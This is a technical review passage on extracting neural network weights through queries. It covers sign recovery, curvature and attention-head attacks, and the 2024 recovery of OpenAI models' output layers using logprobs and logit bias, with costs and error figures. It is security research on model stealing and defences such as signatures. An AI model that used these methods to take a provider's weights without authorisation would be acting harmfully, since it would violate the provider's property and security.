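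An attacker who has recovered the directions must still work out the signs. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, did this using bends the attacker has already collected, with no further queries. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, their method got 506 of 510 signs right in layers two to five, excluding units that almost never switch. They also carried out the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks, but it succeeded only on much smaller ones, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. These inputs were noise, not pictures, but the distilled copies made by Jagielski and colleagues had agreed least with their original on noise.

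Agreement of this kind does not show that an attacker has the right weights, because different weights can give the same labels. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which is largest. Biswas and colleagues made copies of two small networks that agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of test inputs. When they removed one step's access to the original weights, the recovered signs became less accurate but the final agreement stayed high, because later training made up for the mistakes. On two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, agreement was only 56% and 58%, even with privileged access to gradients and hidden activations.

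### The dispute over polynomial time

Hard-label extraction may not take polynomial time if some units rarely switch between on and off. The 2025 attack needs at least two bends for every unit, and it finds them only if its inputs turn the unit on in some cases and off in others. The paper assumes that a polynomial number of queries is enough to achieve this.

Ito and colleagues object that in deep networks it may not. An attacker can safely ignore a unit that is almost always off, because it contributes almost nothing to the output. The problem comes from units that are almost always on, which they call persistent. Because the ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged, a persistent unit affects almost every output without leaving a crease where the attacker is likely to look.

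To find out how common such units are, they trained networks with 20 layers and 256 units in each hidden layer on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing pictures. In each layer, they found the lowest probability of any unit being on and the lowest probability of any unit being off. Both fell exponentially with depth. They then collected a million bends and found that the number of bends from each unit was proportional to how often it switched. Finding the rarest bends therefore takes exponentially more queries as networks get deeper.

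When Ito and colleagues left out just one persistent unit from the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth, collecting more bends improved the estimated directions only up to a point. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker cannot choose the target's width.

This is a good objection, but how much it matters depends on the network. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found no persistent units in their network with eight hidden layers, and the 2025 attack paper described them as rare. The exponential trend was measured on two datasets and one plain design, and no theorem shows that trained networks must follow it.

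Ito and colleagues also give a partial solution. Even when queries cannot reach a persistent unit's own crease, the creases of the next layer reveal the unit's weights combined with that layer's weights. A copy built from these combined weights matches the original as long as the persistent units stay on, which they almost always do. A thief can therefore make a working copy without the exponential work of recovering every weight. But if a unit truly never switches, no number of queries can separate its weights from those of the next layer, so queries cannot show what the unit itself computes.

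### Networks of unknown design

Until recently, nearly all these attacks assumed that the attacker knew the architecture. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed that assumption for fully connected ReLU networks whose raw outputs are visible. The attacker can detect a wrong guess about the architecture from the recovered weights. For example, if a layer has 64 units and the attacker assumes 70, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in six zeros. Shen and colleagues fully extracted a range of networks and concluded that hiding the architecture is not a promising way to protect a model.

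Convolutional networks have more design choices to discover, such as the size of the patch each unit takes as input and how the network pools neighbouring results. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, infer these choices from the pattern of the recovered weights. A unit with a five-by-five-pixel patch has at most 25 nonzero weights per input channel, and their positions outline the patch. The team recovered the exact architecture of every model they tested, both with raw outputs and with labels only, using a few additional queries.

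Keeping the architecture secret therefore adds little protection once an attacker can recover weights. But both results cover only small networks whose inputs the attacker can choose freely.

### Activations without creases

A crease requires an activation function with a corner, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. The method of Canales-Martínez and colleagues extends to leaky ReLUs, and some networks seem easier to attack when they use them. With privileged access, Biswas and colleagues recovered 51 to 57 units in the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network when it used leaky ReLUs, and none when it used ordinary ones. A likely reason is that a leaky unit never completely blocks the signal from earlier layers. Leaky ReLUs did not make recovery easier in every layer or architecture.

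Smooth functions such as the sigmoid have no corner, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues ruled them out for their method. This matters because transformers, the architecture behind current language models, mostly use smooth activations. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each combining attention with a feed-forward network that processes every token's hidden state separately. The feed-forward network commonly uses GELU or SiLU, which look like ReLUs with the corner rounded off.

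In 2026 Roderick Asselineau, Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Brice Minaud extended parameter extraction to a broad class of nonlinear activations. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026), Hasan and Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied a different method to transformers, based on curvature. Smooth functions have curvature, while ReLU networks have none except at the boundaries between their linear regions.

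### Curvature as a mixture of hidden directions

Hasan and Vassilev study a feed-forward network that computes W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ is GELU or SiLU. Each row w of W₁ is the input direction that one hidden unit responds to. The aim is to recover these rows up to length and sign.

The second derivatives of a function with d inputs form a d × d matrix called the Hessian, which describes how the function curves in each direction. A single unit curves only along its own direction w, so its Hessian is a multiple of wwᵀ, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is wᵢwⱼ. For w = (3, 4), the rows of wwᵀ are (9, 12) and (12, 16). The Hessian of any output of the whole network, or of any weighted combination of outputs, is a sum over the m units:

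H = a₁w₁w₁ᵀ + a₂w₂w₂ᵀ + … + aₘwₘwₘᵀ

A unit's coefficient a is its weight in the chosen output multiplied by φ″ at the unit's current input. Choosing a different output or a different input x changes the coefficients but not the directions w, so each Hessian combines the same directions with different coefficients.

One mixture is not enough to identify them, since any pair of perpendicular axes fits the earlier example, x² + y². Suppose the same two units also produce a second output, x² + 2y². With axes u and v rotated by 45°, this becomes 1.5u² + 1.5v² − uv. The uv term involves both axes, so it can't come from units that each respond to only one of them. Only the original axes fit both outputs.

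Hasan and Vassilev's networks had 128 hidden units acting on a 64-dimensional space, so the units' directions could not all be perpendicular. Determining the directions from mixtures requires at least as many known numbers as unknowns. Each mixture is a 64 × 64 Hessian, which has 2,080 distinct entries because it is symmetric. The directions have 128 × 63 = 8,064 unknowns once their lengths are fixed, and each mixture adds 128 unknown coefficients. Four mixtures give 8,320 numbers for 8,576 unknowns, so at least five are needed.

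The experiments fit this count. Hasan and Vassilev trained six small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, three with each activation. Each had four blocks and classified 78% to 80% of test pictures correctly. They measured success by alignment, the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between a recovered direction and the true one. It is 1 for a perfect match and typically about 0.1 for two random directions in 64 dimensions. For one network of each kind, Hasan and Vassilev obtained these results:

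| Mixtures | GELU: average alignment | GELU: directions at 0.90 or better | SiLU: average alignment | SiLU: directions at 0.90 or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0% | 0.52 | 0% |
| 8 | 0.84 | 66% | 0.75 | 36% |
| 16 | 0.92 | 87% | 0.94 | 92% |
| 32 | 0.93 | 88% | 0.96 | 95% |

Across all six networks, the average alignment with 16 mixtures was 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU. The method also worked on all four blocks of one GELU network, where between 81% and 91% of the directions reached an alignment of 0.90.

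Even eight mixtures are enough in principle, but small errors then have large effects on the answer. Hasan and Vassilev attribute the sharp improvement between eight and 16 mixtures to the problem becoming less sensitive to such errors. That can't fully explain it, because the SiLU problem was more sensitive than the other throughout, yet gave better results with 16 or more mixtures.

The attack used 8,193 queries (2d² + 1 for d = 64), enough to estimate every second derivative at one point. Each response contains all 64 outputs, so the same queries supply all the mixtures. The number of queries grows with the square of the dimension and would be about 34 million for a hidden dimension of 4,096. On one network, the method scored 0.920 with second derivatives estimated from queries and 0.934 with exact ones, so most of the error came from separating the mixtures, not from estimating the derivatives.

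An alignment of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23°. That is far better than chance, but much less precise than the attacks on ReLU networks, which recover weights to ten decimal places. An attacker also has no direct way to check how accurate the recovered directions are. With four mixtures, the directions could reproduce the measured Hessians closely and still be wrong, which is also a problem with sparse autoencoders.

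Hasan and Vassilev then tested whether the directions were good enough to build a replacement for the feed-forward network. They kept the recovered directions fixed, fitted the remaining weights to another 12,000 queries, and put the replacement into the original classifier. The modified classifier chose the same class as the original on 92.8% of test images for GELU and 95.0% for SiLU. Its accuracy fell by 1.24 percentage points for GELU and 0.57 for SiLU. These figures are limited evidence of the directions' quality, because the rest of the classifier was unchanged and Hasan and Vassilev do not report how a replacement fitted without the recovered directions would have done.

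The method's most important limit is the access it assumes. The attacker must be able to feed chosen vectors directly into one feed-forward network inside the transformer and read its raw output vector, and must know the network's dimensions and activation function. Ordinary APIs do not offer this kind of representation-space access to a single block, but Hasan and Vassilev suggest that it could arise where a provider splits a model into modules that run separately. Many current language models also use gated feed-forward networks, which multiply two sets of units together. The Hessians of these networks contain terms that mix the two sets, which the method does not cover.

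Massimo Fornasier and colleagues had already used second derivatives to identify the weights of smooth networks with one hidden layer, including networks with more units than dimensions. Hasan and Vassilev show that the approach also works on the trained parts of a transformer, though with weaker guarantees than Liu's. They prove only that, under a condition they checked numerically, no other solution lies close to the true one.

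### Attention

The other main part of a transformer block is attention, and a single attention head is surprisingly easy to recover. Bhattamishra and colleagues consider a head that reads a sequence of vectors x₁, …, x_N and returns one number:

f = α₁(x₁·v) + α₂(x₂·v) + … + α_N(x_N·v)

The weights α measure how much attention each position receives. They are the softmax of the scores xᵢ·Wx_N, which compare each vector xᵢ with the final vector x_N. The unknowns are the vector v and the d × d matrix W.

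Varying the sequence length makes it possible to recover v and W separately. In a sequence of one vector, that vector gets all the attention, so the output is x·v and does not depend on W. In a sequence of two, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid of the difference between two scores. Once v is known, this difference can be calculated from the output, and it is linear in W, just as the log-odds in logistic regression are linear in the weights. Recovering v takes d queries and recovering W takes d², for a total of 4,160 when d is 64 and about 17 million when d is 4,096.

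Recovering a real attention head takes fewer queries because the head compares vectors in a smaller space with r dimensions. This limits the rank of W, so the number of queries is proportional to rd. With d = 4,096 and r = 128, rd is about 520,000, a thirty-second of d², although the proof leaves a constant factor unspecified.

Recovery also tolerates some error in the outputs. Inverting the sigmoid is unstable where its output is close to 0 or 1, so Bhattamishra and colleagues keep it in its middle range. They prove that a constant multiple of d² queries is still enough if the error is below a limit proportional to 1/d. Under stronger assumptions, knowing only whether each output is positive is enough.

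A ReLU network with one hidden layer is much harder to learn from queries than this head, although it too has one matrix, one vector and one nonlinearity. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that passing the head's output through such a network, which gives a one-layer transformer, makes the attention weights no harder to recover. The ReLU network then needs a separate algorithm, and the known ones have conditions, such as the linear independence that Milli and colleagues required.

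The result does not carry over to several heads whose outputs are added together. Suppose two heads have the same matrix W, so they attend to the same positions. If their vectors are 0.3b and 0.7b, their outputs add up to the output of a single head with vector b. The same is true for 0.5b and 0.5b, or any other pair that adds up to b. No query can distinguish these cases, so the parameters of multi-head attention are not identifiable in general.

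The counterexample rules out a guarantee that covers every possible set of weights. It does not show that the weights of typical trained heads are ambiguous, since two heads in a trained model are unlikely to have exactly the same W. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that the heads are identifiable, apart from their order, if they work in mutually perpendicular subspaces. Both results cover special cases, and very little is known about the cases between them. It is not even clear whether any algorithm can decide if two complete sets of multi-head weights compute the same function.

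## How the output layer of production language models was extracted

The attacks on hidden layers start at a network's input and need finer control over it than tokens allow. They also cannot handle a commercial language model's attention and normalization steps. In early 2024, two teams, Carlini and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues, avoided these obstacles by starting at the output. Both relied on the model's final layer, a single matrix multiplication that restricts the possible outputs in the same way whatever the earlier layers do.

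### The softmax bottleneck

The output layer W has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each entry of the final hidden state h. It has many more rows than columns. In LLaMA 65B, it has 32,000 rows and 8,192 columns. Every logit vector is a weighted sum of the columns, with the entries of h as the weights. LLaMA 65B's logit vectors therefore all lie in an 8,192-dimensional subspace of the 32,000-dimensional logit space.

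Zhilin Yang and colleagues described this restriction, the softmax bottleneck, in 2018 while studying the quality of language models rather than their security. According to *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), they suspected that natural text has no clean low-dimensional structure. If so, no amount of training can make a model with this kind of output layer match the true next-token probabilities. The bottleneck need not stop a model from ranking the right token first. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) points out that a model that always outputs its top-ranked token therefore loses nothing in theory, and instead studies how the layer hinders training.

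A toy model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of two shows why the bottleneck matters for security. Let the rows of its output layer be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three hidden states then give these logits:

| Hidden state | Logits |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, −1) |
| (2, 3) | (2, 3, 5, −1) |

The third logit vector is twice the first plus three times the second. An outsider can check this from the right-hand column alone, without knowing the hidden states. The first two vectors span a plane, and the third lies in that plane, as will every later one. The outsider can conclude that the hidden dimension is two. The toy model can never produce the logits (2, 3, 0, 0), because they lie outside the plane.

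The rank of a collection of vectors is the number of independent vectors in it. Carlini and colleagues state in a lemma that the rank of a collection of logit vectors never exceeds the hidden dimension. The rank equals the hidden dimension once the collection is large and varied enough, unless the columns of W or the hidden states span a space of lower dimension.

Services usually return logprobs rather than logits, but this makes little difference because the two differ by the same constant in every entry of an output. Subtracting the average entry from each vector removes that constant. The logits (2, 3, 5, −1) become (−0.25, 0.75, 2.75, −3.25), and so do the logprobs of the same output. The third centred vector is still twice the first plus three times the second.

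### Many matrices with the same span

An outsider who has found the plane also knows a good deal about W, because the columns of W span it. In the toy model the columns are (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1). But any two independent vectors in the plane span it equally well, so the outsider cannot tell which two are the real columns. Here are the original matrix and two substitutes, with the hidden state that each one needs to produce the logits (2, 3, 5, −1):

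| | Original | Skewed | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Token 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Token 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| Token 4 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Hidden state | (2, 3) | (−1, 3) | (−3, 2) |

With the skewed matrix, for example, the logit of token 3 is 1 × (−1) + 2 × 3 = 5, which is correct. In general, replacing W with WG and h with G⁻¹h leaves the logits the same for any invertible matrix G with as many rows as the hidden state has entries.

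This protects W only if the earlier layers can produce the altered hidden states, and Carlini and colleagues prove that they can. For a transformer without normalization, they show how to construct, for every G, a second set of weights that has a different output layer but gives identical outputs. Normalization restricts G to rotations and reflections, which still leaves more than one possible W. No set of queries can therefore reveal W exactly. Their practical method does not use this restriction, so it recovers W only up to an arbitrary invertible G.

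Some facts about the tokens can be determined despite this ambiguity. In all three matrices, the row for token 1 is halfway between the rows for tokens 3 and 4. The logit of token 1 is therefore always the average of theirs, so it can tie for the highest but never be the only highest. Finlayson and colleagues note that outsiders can identify such tokens without knowing W itself. Andreas Grivas and colleagues found in 2022 that these tokens are possible in theory but rare in practice.

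Multiplying by G can change other properties, such as the distances between rows. The rows for tokens 1 and 2 are 1.41 apart in the original and rotated matrices but 1 apart in the skewed one. An interpretability researcher therefore could not tell from WG which tokens the model represents in similar ways.

The hidden states have the same ambiguity. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that a fixed selection of a model's output probabilities, after a logarithmic transformation, is a linear function of its final hidden state. In the toy model, the first two logits are the hidden state. Someone with complete scores therefore has the final hidden state for every output, but in unknown coordinates. These states are still useful for interpretability, because a linear probe can find the same properties in the unknown coordinates as in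 the original ones.

### Tests on open models

In the toy example, the third vector lies exactly in the plane. A real model rounds its numbers, so each new logit vector lies slightly outside the subspace, and a strict count of independent vectors would keep rising. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated singular values, which measure how far a set of vectors extends in each of a series of perpendicular directions. These values are large for directions within the subspace and tiny for directions created by rounding, so the number of values before the sharp drop gives the hidden dimension.

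They illustrated this with Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 outputs there was no drop, because every output added a new direction. With more, the number of significant singular values stopped rising. They then tested six open models, for which they could check the answers:

| Model | True hidden dimension | Measured | Error in recovered matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
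| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

The last column gives the root-mean-square difference between the recovered and true weights. The weights of a randomly initialized model differ from the true ones by about 0.02, which is 30 to 670 times the values in that column. Storing the weights of LLaMA 7B in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 did not meaningfully change the measured dimension.

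The researchers measured these errors after using the true matrix to find the best G. This is a fair test of whether the method finds the right subspace, but an attacker doesn't have the true matrix and so recovers WG without knowing G.

The method measures the number of dimensions that affect a model's outputs, which can be smaller than the number its designers chose. For GPT-2 Small, it found 757 dimensions, 11 fewer than the designed 768. Carlini and colleagues confirmed this count by looking inside the model, where the final hidden states spanned only 757 dimensions over 10,000 queries. When they ran the model in more precise 64-bit arithmetic, the hidden states used all 768 dimensions, but about a dozen of them only very weakly. In ordinary use, rounding hides those weak dimensions, and the model behaves as if it did not have them.

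The same outputs also revealed which type of normalization a model uses. Language models normalize the hidden state just before the output layer, usually in one of two ways. Root-mean-square normalization only rescales the hidden state, while layer normalization first subtracts the average of its entries from each entry. This subtraction removes one dimension, but a constant added afterwards usually hides the loss. Carlini and colleagues cancelled the constant by subtracting the average output from every output. The measured dimension then fell by one in models with layer normalization and stayed the same in the others. The researchers checked the test on GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models, whose designs are public, before applying it to two commercial models.

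### Results on OpenAI's models

OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users set a logit bias, a number added to the logits of chosen tokens to make the model use them more or less often. By combining the two features, users could recover the scores of the entire vocabulary.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five models that were available on 1 January 2024:

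| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of measuring it | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five measured dimensions were exactly right and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the last two. The first three models had been retired by then. The team recovered the full matrix only for ada and babbage, for $16 in total. After alignment, the recovered matrices differed from the real ones by 0.0005 and 0.0007, much like the GPT-2 results. To keep the other three models' weights secure, the team did not extract their matrices and estimated the cost of doing so from the models' sizes. The normalization test showed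 that ada and babbage used layer normalization. The team devised that test after deleting the GPT-3.5 data.

Finlayson and colleagues measured another version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024, for less than $1,000. They collected nearly 6,000 complete outputs and found the drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th singular values. Their data were noisier because the API could return slightly different scores for the same request. They also had no confirmation from OpenAI.

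Their published estimate is nevertheless 4,096. They reasoned that developers usually choose powers of two, and that faulty outputs can only make the dimension look larger. For example, if 504 outputs were corrupted, a model with 4,096 dimensions would appear to have 4,600. This is plausible, but it is more a guess about OpenAI's habits than a measurement, and OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536, which is not a power of two. The data support only an upper limit of about 4,650.

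Finlayson and colleagues also estimated the size of the whole model. Most known transformers with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have about 7 billion weights, so the researchers thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably had about that many. They added that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its weights for each token. The hidden dimension was itself uncertain, and it does not determine the number of weights on its own.

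### The output layer as a share of the model

The output layer of LLaMA 65B has 8,192 × 32,000 entries, or about 262 million. That is more than 200 times the number of weights in the eight-layer network that Canales-Martínez and colleagues attacked. It is only about 0.4% of LLaMA 65B, whereas the 131 million entries in LLaMA 7B's output layer are nearly 2% of that model. The share tends to shrink as models grow, because the output layer grows in proportion to the hidden dimension, while the matrices inside each transformer block grow with the square of that dimension.

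An extraction doesn't recover even all of that 0.4%. For LLaMA 65B, the unknown matrix G has 8,192 × 8,192 entries, or about 67 million, so roughly a quarter of the information in the layer is missing.

This method cannot recover the rest of the model. The network that computes the final hidden state is nonlinear, and the final hidden states do not stay in a small subspace that would reveal the preceding layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond one layer, and no immediate practical consequences of knowing the layer they had recovered. Finlayson and colleagues thought that knowing the hidden dimension would not help a competitor improve its own model.

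A thief would therefore gain much less from this extraction than from distillation. The result was important mainly because it was the first to recover exact information about the weights of a deployed transformer. It also showed how much an apparently harmless API feature can reveal.

### The ellipse

Normalization rules out most choices of G, so a model's outputs contain more information about W than the 2024 extraction used. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) studied how much more an outsider could recover, and at what cost, in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*.

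Normalization gives every final hidden state the same length, apart from fixed scaling factors that one can treat as part of W. The hidden states therefore lie on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches and tilts this sphere, so a model's logits lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse within the subspace. A constant added during normalization can shift the ellipse away from the origin but does not change its shape.

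Suppose that the toy model normalizes its hidden states to length 1, and that three of them are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). An outsider who sees the logits can test each substitute matrix by working out which hidden states it would need:

| Matrix | Hidden states it would need | Their lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) | 1, 1, 1 |
| Skewed | (1, 0), (−1, 1), (−0.2, 0.8) | 1, 1.41, 0.82 |
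| Rotated | (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−0.8, 0.6) | 1, 1, 1 |

The skewed matrix needs hidden states of different lengths, which normalization does not allow, so the outsider can reject it. The rotated matrix would pass the test for any number of outputs. Fitting the ellipse therefore determines W up to a rotation or reflection. For LLaMA 65B, this would reduce the number of unknowns from about 67 million to 34 million. It would also reveal the distances between the tokens' rows, since rotations and reflections leave distances unchanged.

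Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in using the ellipse as a signature, to identify which model produced an output, than in stealing W. They tested this on the open models Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss. A model's subspace also identifies it, so they first moved each model's outputs into the subspaces of the others, leaving only the ellipse to distinguish them. They then measured how far every output was from every ellipse. The ellipse of the model that produced the output was always the closest, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the last version saved before it. One output is enough, provided it includes the scores of all the tokens.

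Anyone who knows the subspace can easily forge new vectors inside it. Forging a new point on the ellipse seems to require knowing the ellipse, which outsiders can learn only by fitting it to many outputs, as far as anyone knows. Finlayson and colleagues call the signature "forgery-resistant" rather than unforgeable because they cannot rule out an easier method. Fitting the ellipse also becomes only polynomially harder as the hidden dimension grows, which is far below the standard that cryptographers expect.

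### The cost of fitting the ellipse

Finding the subspace takes about as many complete outputs as the model has hidden dimensions. Fitting the ellipse takes many more, because the equation of an ellipse in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients. There are 5 for an ellipse in a plane, 131,840 for a hidden dimension of 512, and about 8.4 million for 4,096.

If an API reveals only a few scores at a time, each of these outputs takes a number of queries proportional to d, so the total number of queries grows with d³. The cost grows slightly faster, because an attacker who has used up the short prompts must pay for longer ones. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the outputs would cost $1,056 for babbage-002 and about $151,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, assuming the latter has a hidden dimension of 4,650. The outputs would cost more than $16 million for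 a hypothetical model with 70 billion weights, priced like GPT-4 Turbo.

The computation is a bigger obstacle than the price of the queries, which a large company or a government could afford. Standard methods solve a system of equations in time proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns. Here the number of unknowns grows with the square of the hidden dimension d, so the time grows with d⁶. Increasing d from 64 to 8,192 multiplies the time by more than four trillion. The best known method designed for ellipses also needs memory proportional to d⁴, which is on the order of 10¹⁵ numbers for d = 8,192.

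Finlayson and colleagues timed the fitting for dimensions from 8 to 256 on 64 processors and extrapolated that a typical model with 70 billion weights would take thousands of years. They warn that this is only a rough indication, and the extrapolation covers a 32-fold increase in dimension. But fitting time grows with the sixth power of the dimension, and even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the task would still take decades.

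Researchers have recovered the ellipse only for tiny models. Carlini and colleagues recovered it in 2024 for Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights. The 2025 study used a language model with one million weights and a hidden dimension of 64. The recovered ellipse was very close to the true one in shape, orientation and position, but slightly less stretched, because normalization in practice adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which leaves the hidden states just inside the sphere. The earlier fitting method sometimes failed on small models for the same reason, returning a surface that was not an ellipse. The effect is weaker in larger models, where the obstacle is computing time.

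### Newer measurements of deployed models

Nobody appears to have published another recovery of weights from a deployed commercial language model since the 2024 attack. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of hosted language models, found through searches up to June 2026, and they still use the 2024 attack as their example of weights stolen through an API. Providers have since restricted the features the attack relied on, and *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that major models no longer accept the queries it used.

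Even so, the hidden dimension may not be completely secret. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang et al., 2026) assumes an API that returns only the logprob of each token the model generates. In tests on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion weights, the estimates of the hidden dimension were wrong by 23% on average, exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. The average error was about 40% for a group of larger models, with 4 billion weights or more, which are closer to what companies sell.

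That is much less accurate than the 2024 attack, which got the dimension exactly right for all five OpenAI models. It is also 12 to 190 times as expensive. The median target took about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million tokens. By also timing the model's responses, Ellis and colleagues estimated the number of layers and the total number of weights, with average errors of about 53% for models with at least 3 billion weights. They did not recover any weights or test a commercial model. A determined outsider might therefore learn the approximate size of a model through a restricted API, but these methods do not make it possible again to extract the output layer.

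An outsider may be able to estimate a model's size without any scores. Ellis and colleagues describe a 2026 method in which Li asks a model obscure factual questions. A model can answer these only if it has memorized the facts, and memorizing more facts takes more weights. Li therefore estimates the number of weights from the proportion of correct answers, using open models of known size for calibration.

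*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) finds low-dimensional structure beyond the output layer, in the logits over whole sequences of tokens, without examining the weights or assuming a particular architecture. This structure describes what a model computes but does not reveal the matrices the model uses to compute it.

More recently, Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that 20 logprobs from a single request are enough to identify the number format a model uses for its logits. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, as did Google's Gemini 2.0, while the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one.

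## What scores, explanations and activations reveal

OpenAI offered logprobs and logit bias as conveniences for developers. Other outputs exist to help people understand a model. A bank may have to tell an applicant why its model turned them down, and a researcher may ask to see the hidden states behind an answer. In these cases the provider supplies an interpretability result directly, so the outsider doesn't need an algorithm like Liu's to get it. For the simplest models, an explanation can be the weights. A language model's scores and hidden states also reveal a lot, but much of it is about the input.

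### Gradients

A common way to explain a prediction is to calculate its gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes. For an image, the gradient has a number for every pixel or colour value, and developers display it as a saliency map that highlights the most influential parts.

In the linear model f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5x₃, raising x₁ by one always raises the output by 3, and the other weights work the same way. The gradient is therefore (3, −2, 5) at every input, so an explanation that returns the gradient reveals all the weights. A prediction is only one number, so an outsider without the gradient needs three well-chosen predictions to work out the weights. For a linear model with d input variables, an outsider needs either d such predictions or one gradient.

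*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) examined how far this advantage extends. It remains when a sigmoid is applied to the linear model's output, because the gradient is then the weight vector multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the output after the sigmoid. If p is 0.8, the gradient is 0.16 times the weights, and dividing by 0.16 recovers them.

Gradients also help with the creases of a ReLU network, where the change in slope reveals the direction of a unit's weights but not its sign. An attacker can get that change directly by comparing the gradients on either side of the crease. With only predictions, an attacker needs about d of them to estimate each gradient, where d is the number of inputs. For a network with one hidden layer of h units, Milli and colleagues prove that the number of gradient queries grows only as h log h, whereas the number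 of predictions needed is at least proportional to dh. This theorem requires the units' weight directions to be linearly independent.

They had no theorem for deeper networks. Instead they trained a copy to match both the target's outputs and its gradients, and compared it with a copy trained on outputs alone:

| Target | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
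| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10,000 |

For two larger image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by only a factor of about ten, even though each gradient for a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers. This reduction shrank as the models became more complex. It also depended on the attacker's guess about the architecture, and gradients helped very little when the attacker trained a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

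Except for the one-layer network, these experiments measured the copy's accuracy on test images, not whether its weights matched the target's. They show that gradients make distillation more efficient, which is a weaker result than parameter extraction. The explanation API was also hypothetical.

Developers often process gradients before showing them. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients at many slightly noisy copies of the input to produce a cleaner map. Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between these averages and raw gradients for copying a model. Later evidence is more mixed. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday reviewed 25 attacks that use explanations in 2026. One of these, MEGEX, used gradients to train a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier without any real images. The copy reached 81% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million for a method that saw only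 predictions. Processed gradients worked for MEGEX on two easier datasets but were less effective on CIFAR-10.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to an input that would have changed the decision, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned £3,000 more". Such explanations are popular because rejected applicants can act on them. Each one also reveals a point close to the model's decision boundary.

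Suppose a bank approves any application for which 3x + 4y is at least 25, and an applicant at (0, 0) asks what would have to change. If the service returns the nearest approved point by ordinary straight-line distance, the applicant receives (3, 4). This single explanation reveals the entire model. The shortest path to the approval boundary is perpendicular to it, and so is the weight vector of a linear model, so the change from (0, 0) to (3, 4) gives the weights up to scale. The new point also lies on the boundary, so the threshold for weights of 3 and 4 is 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25.

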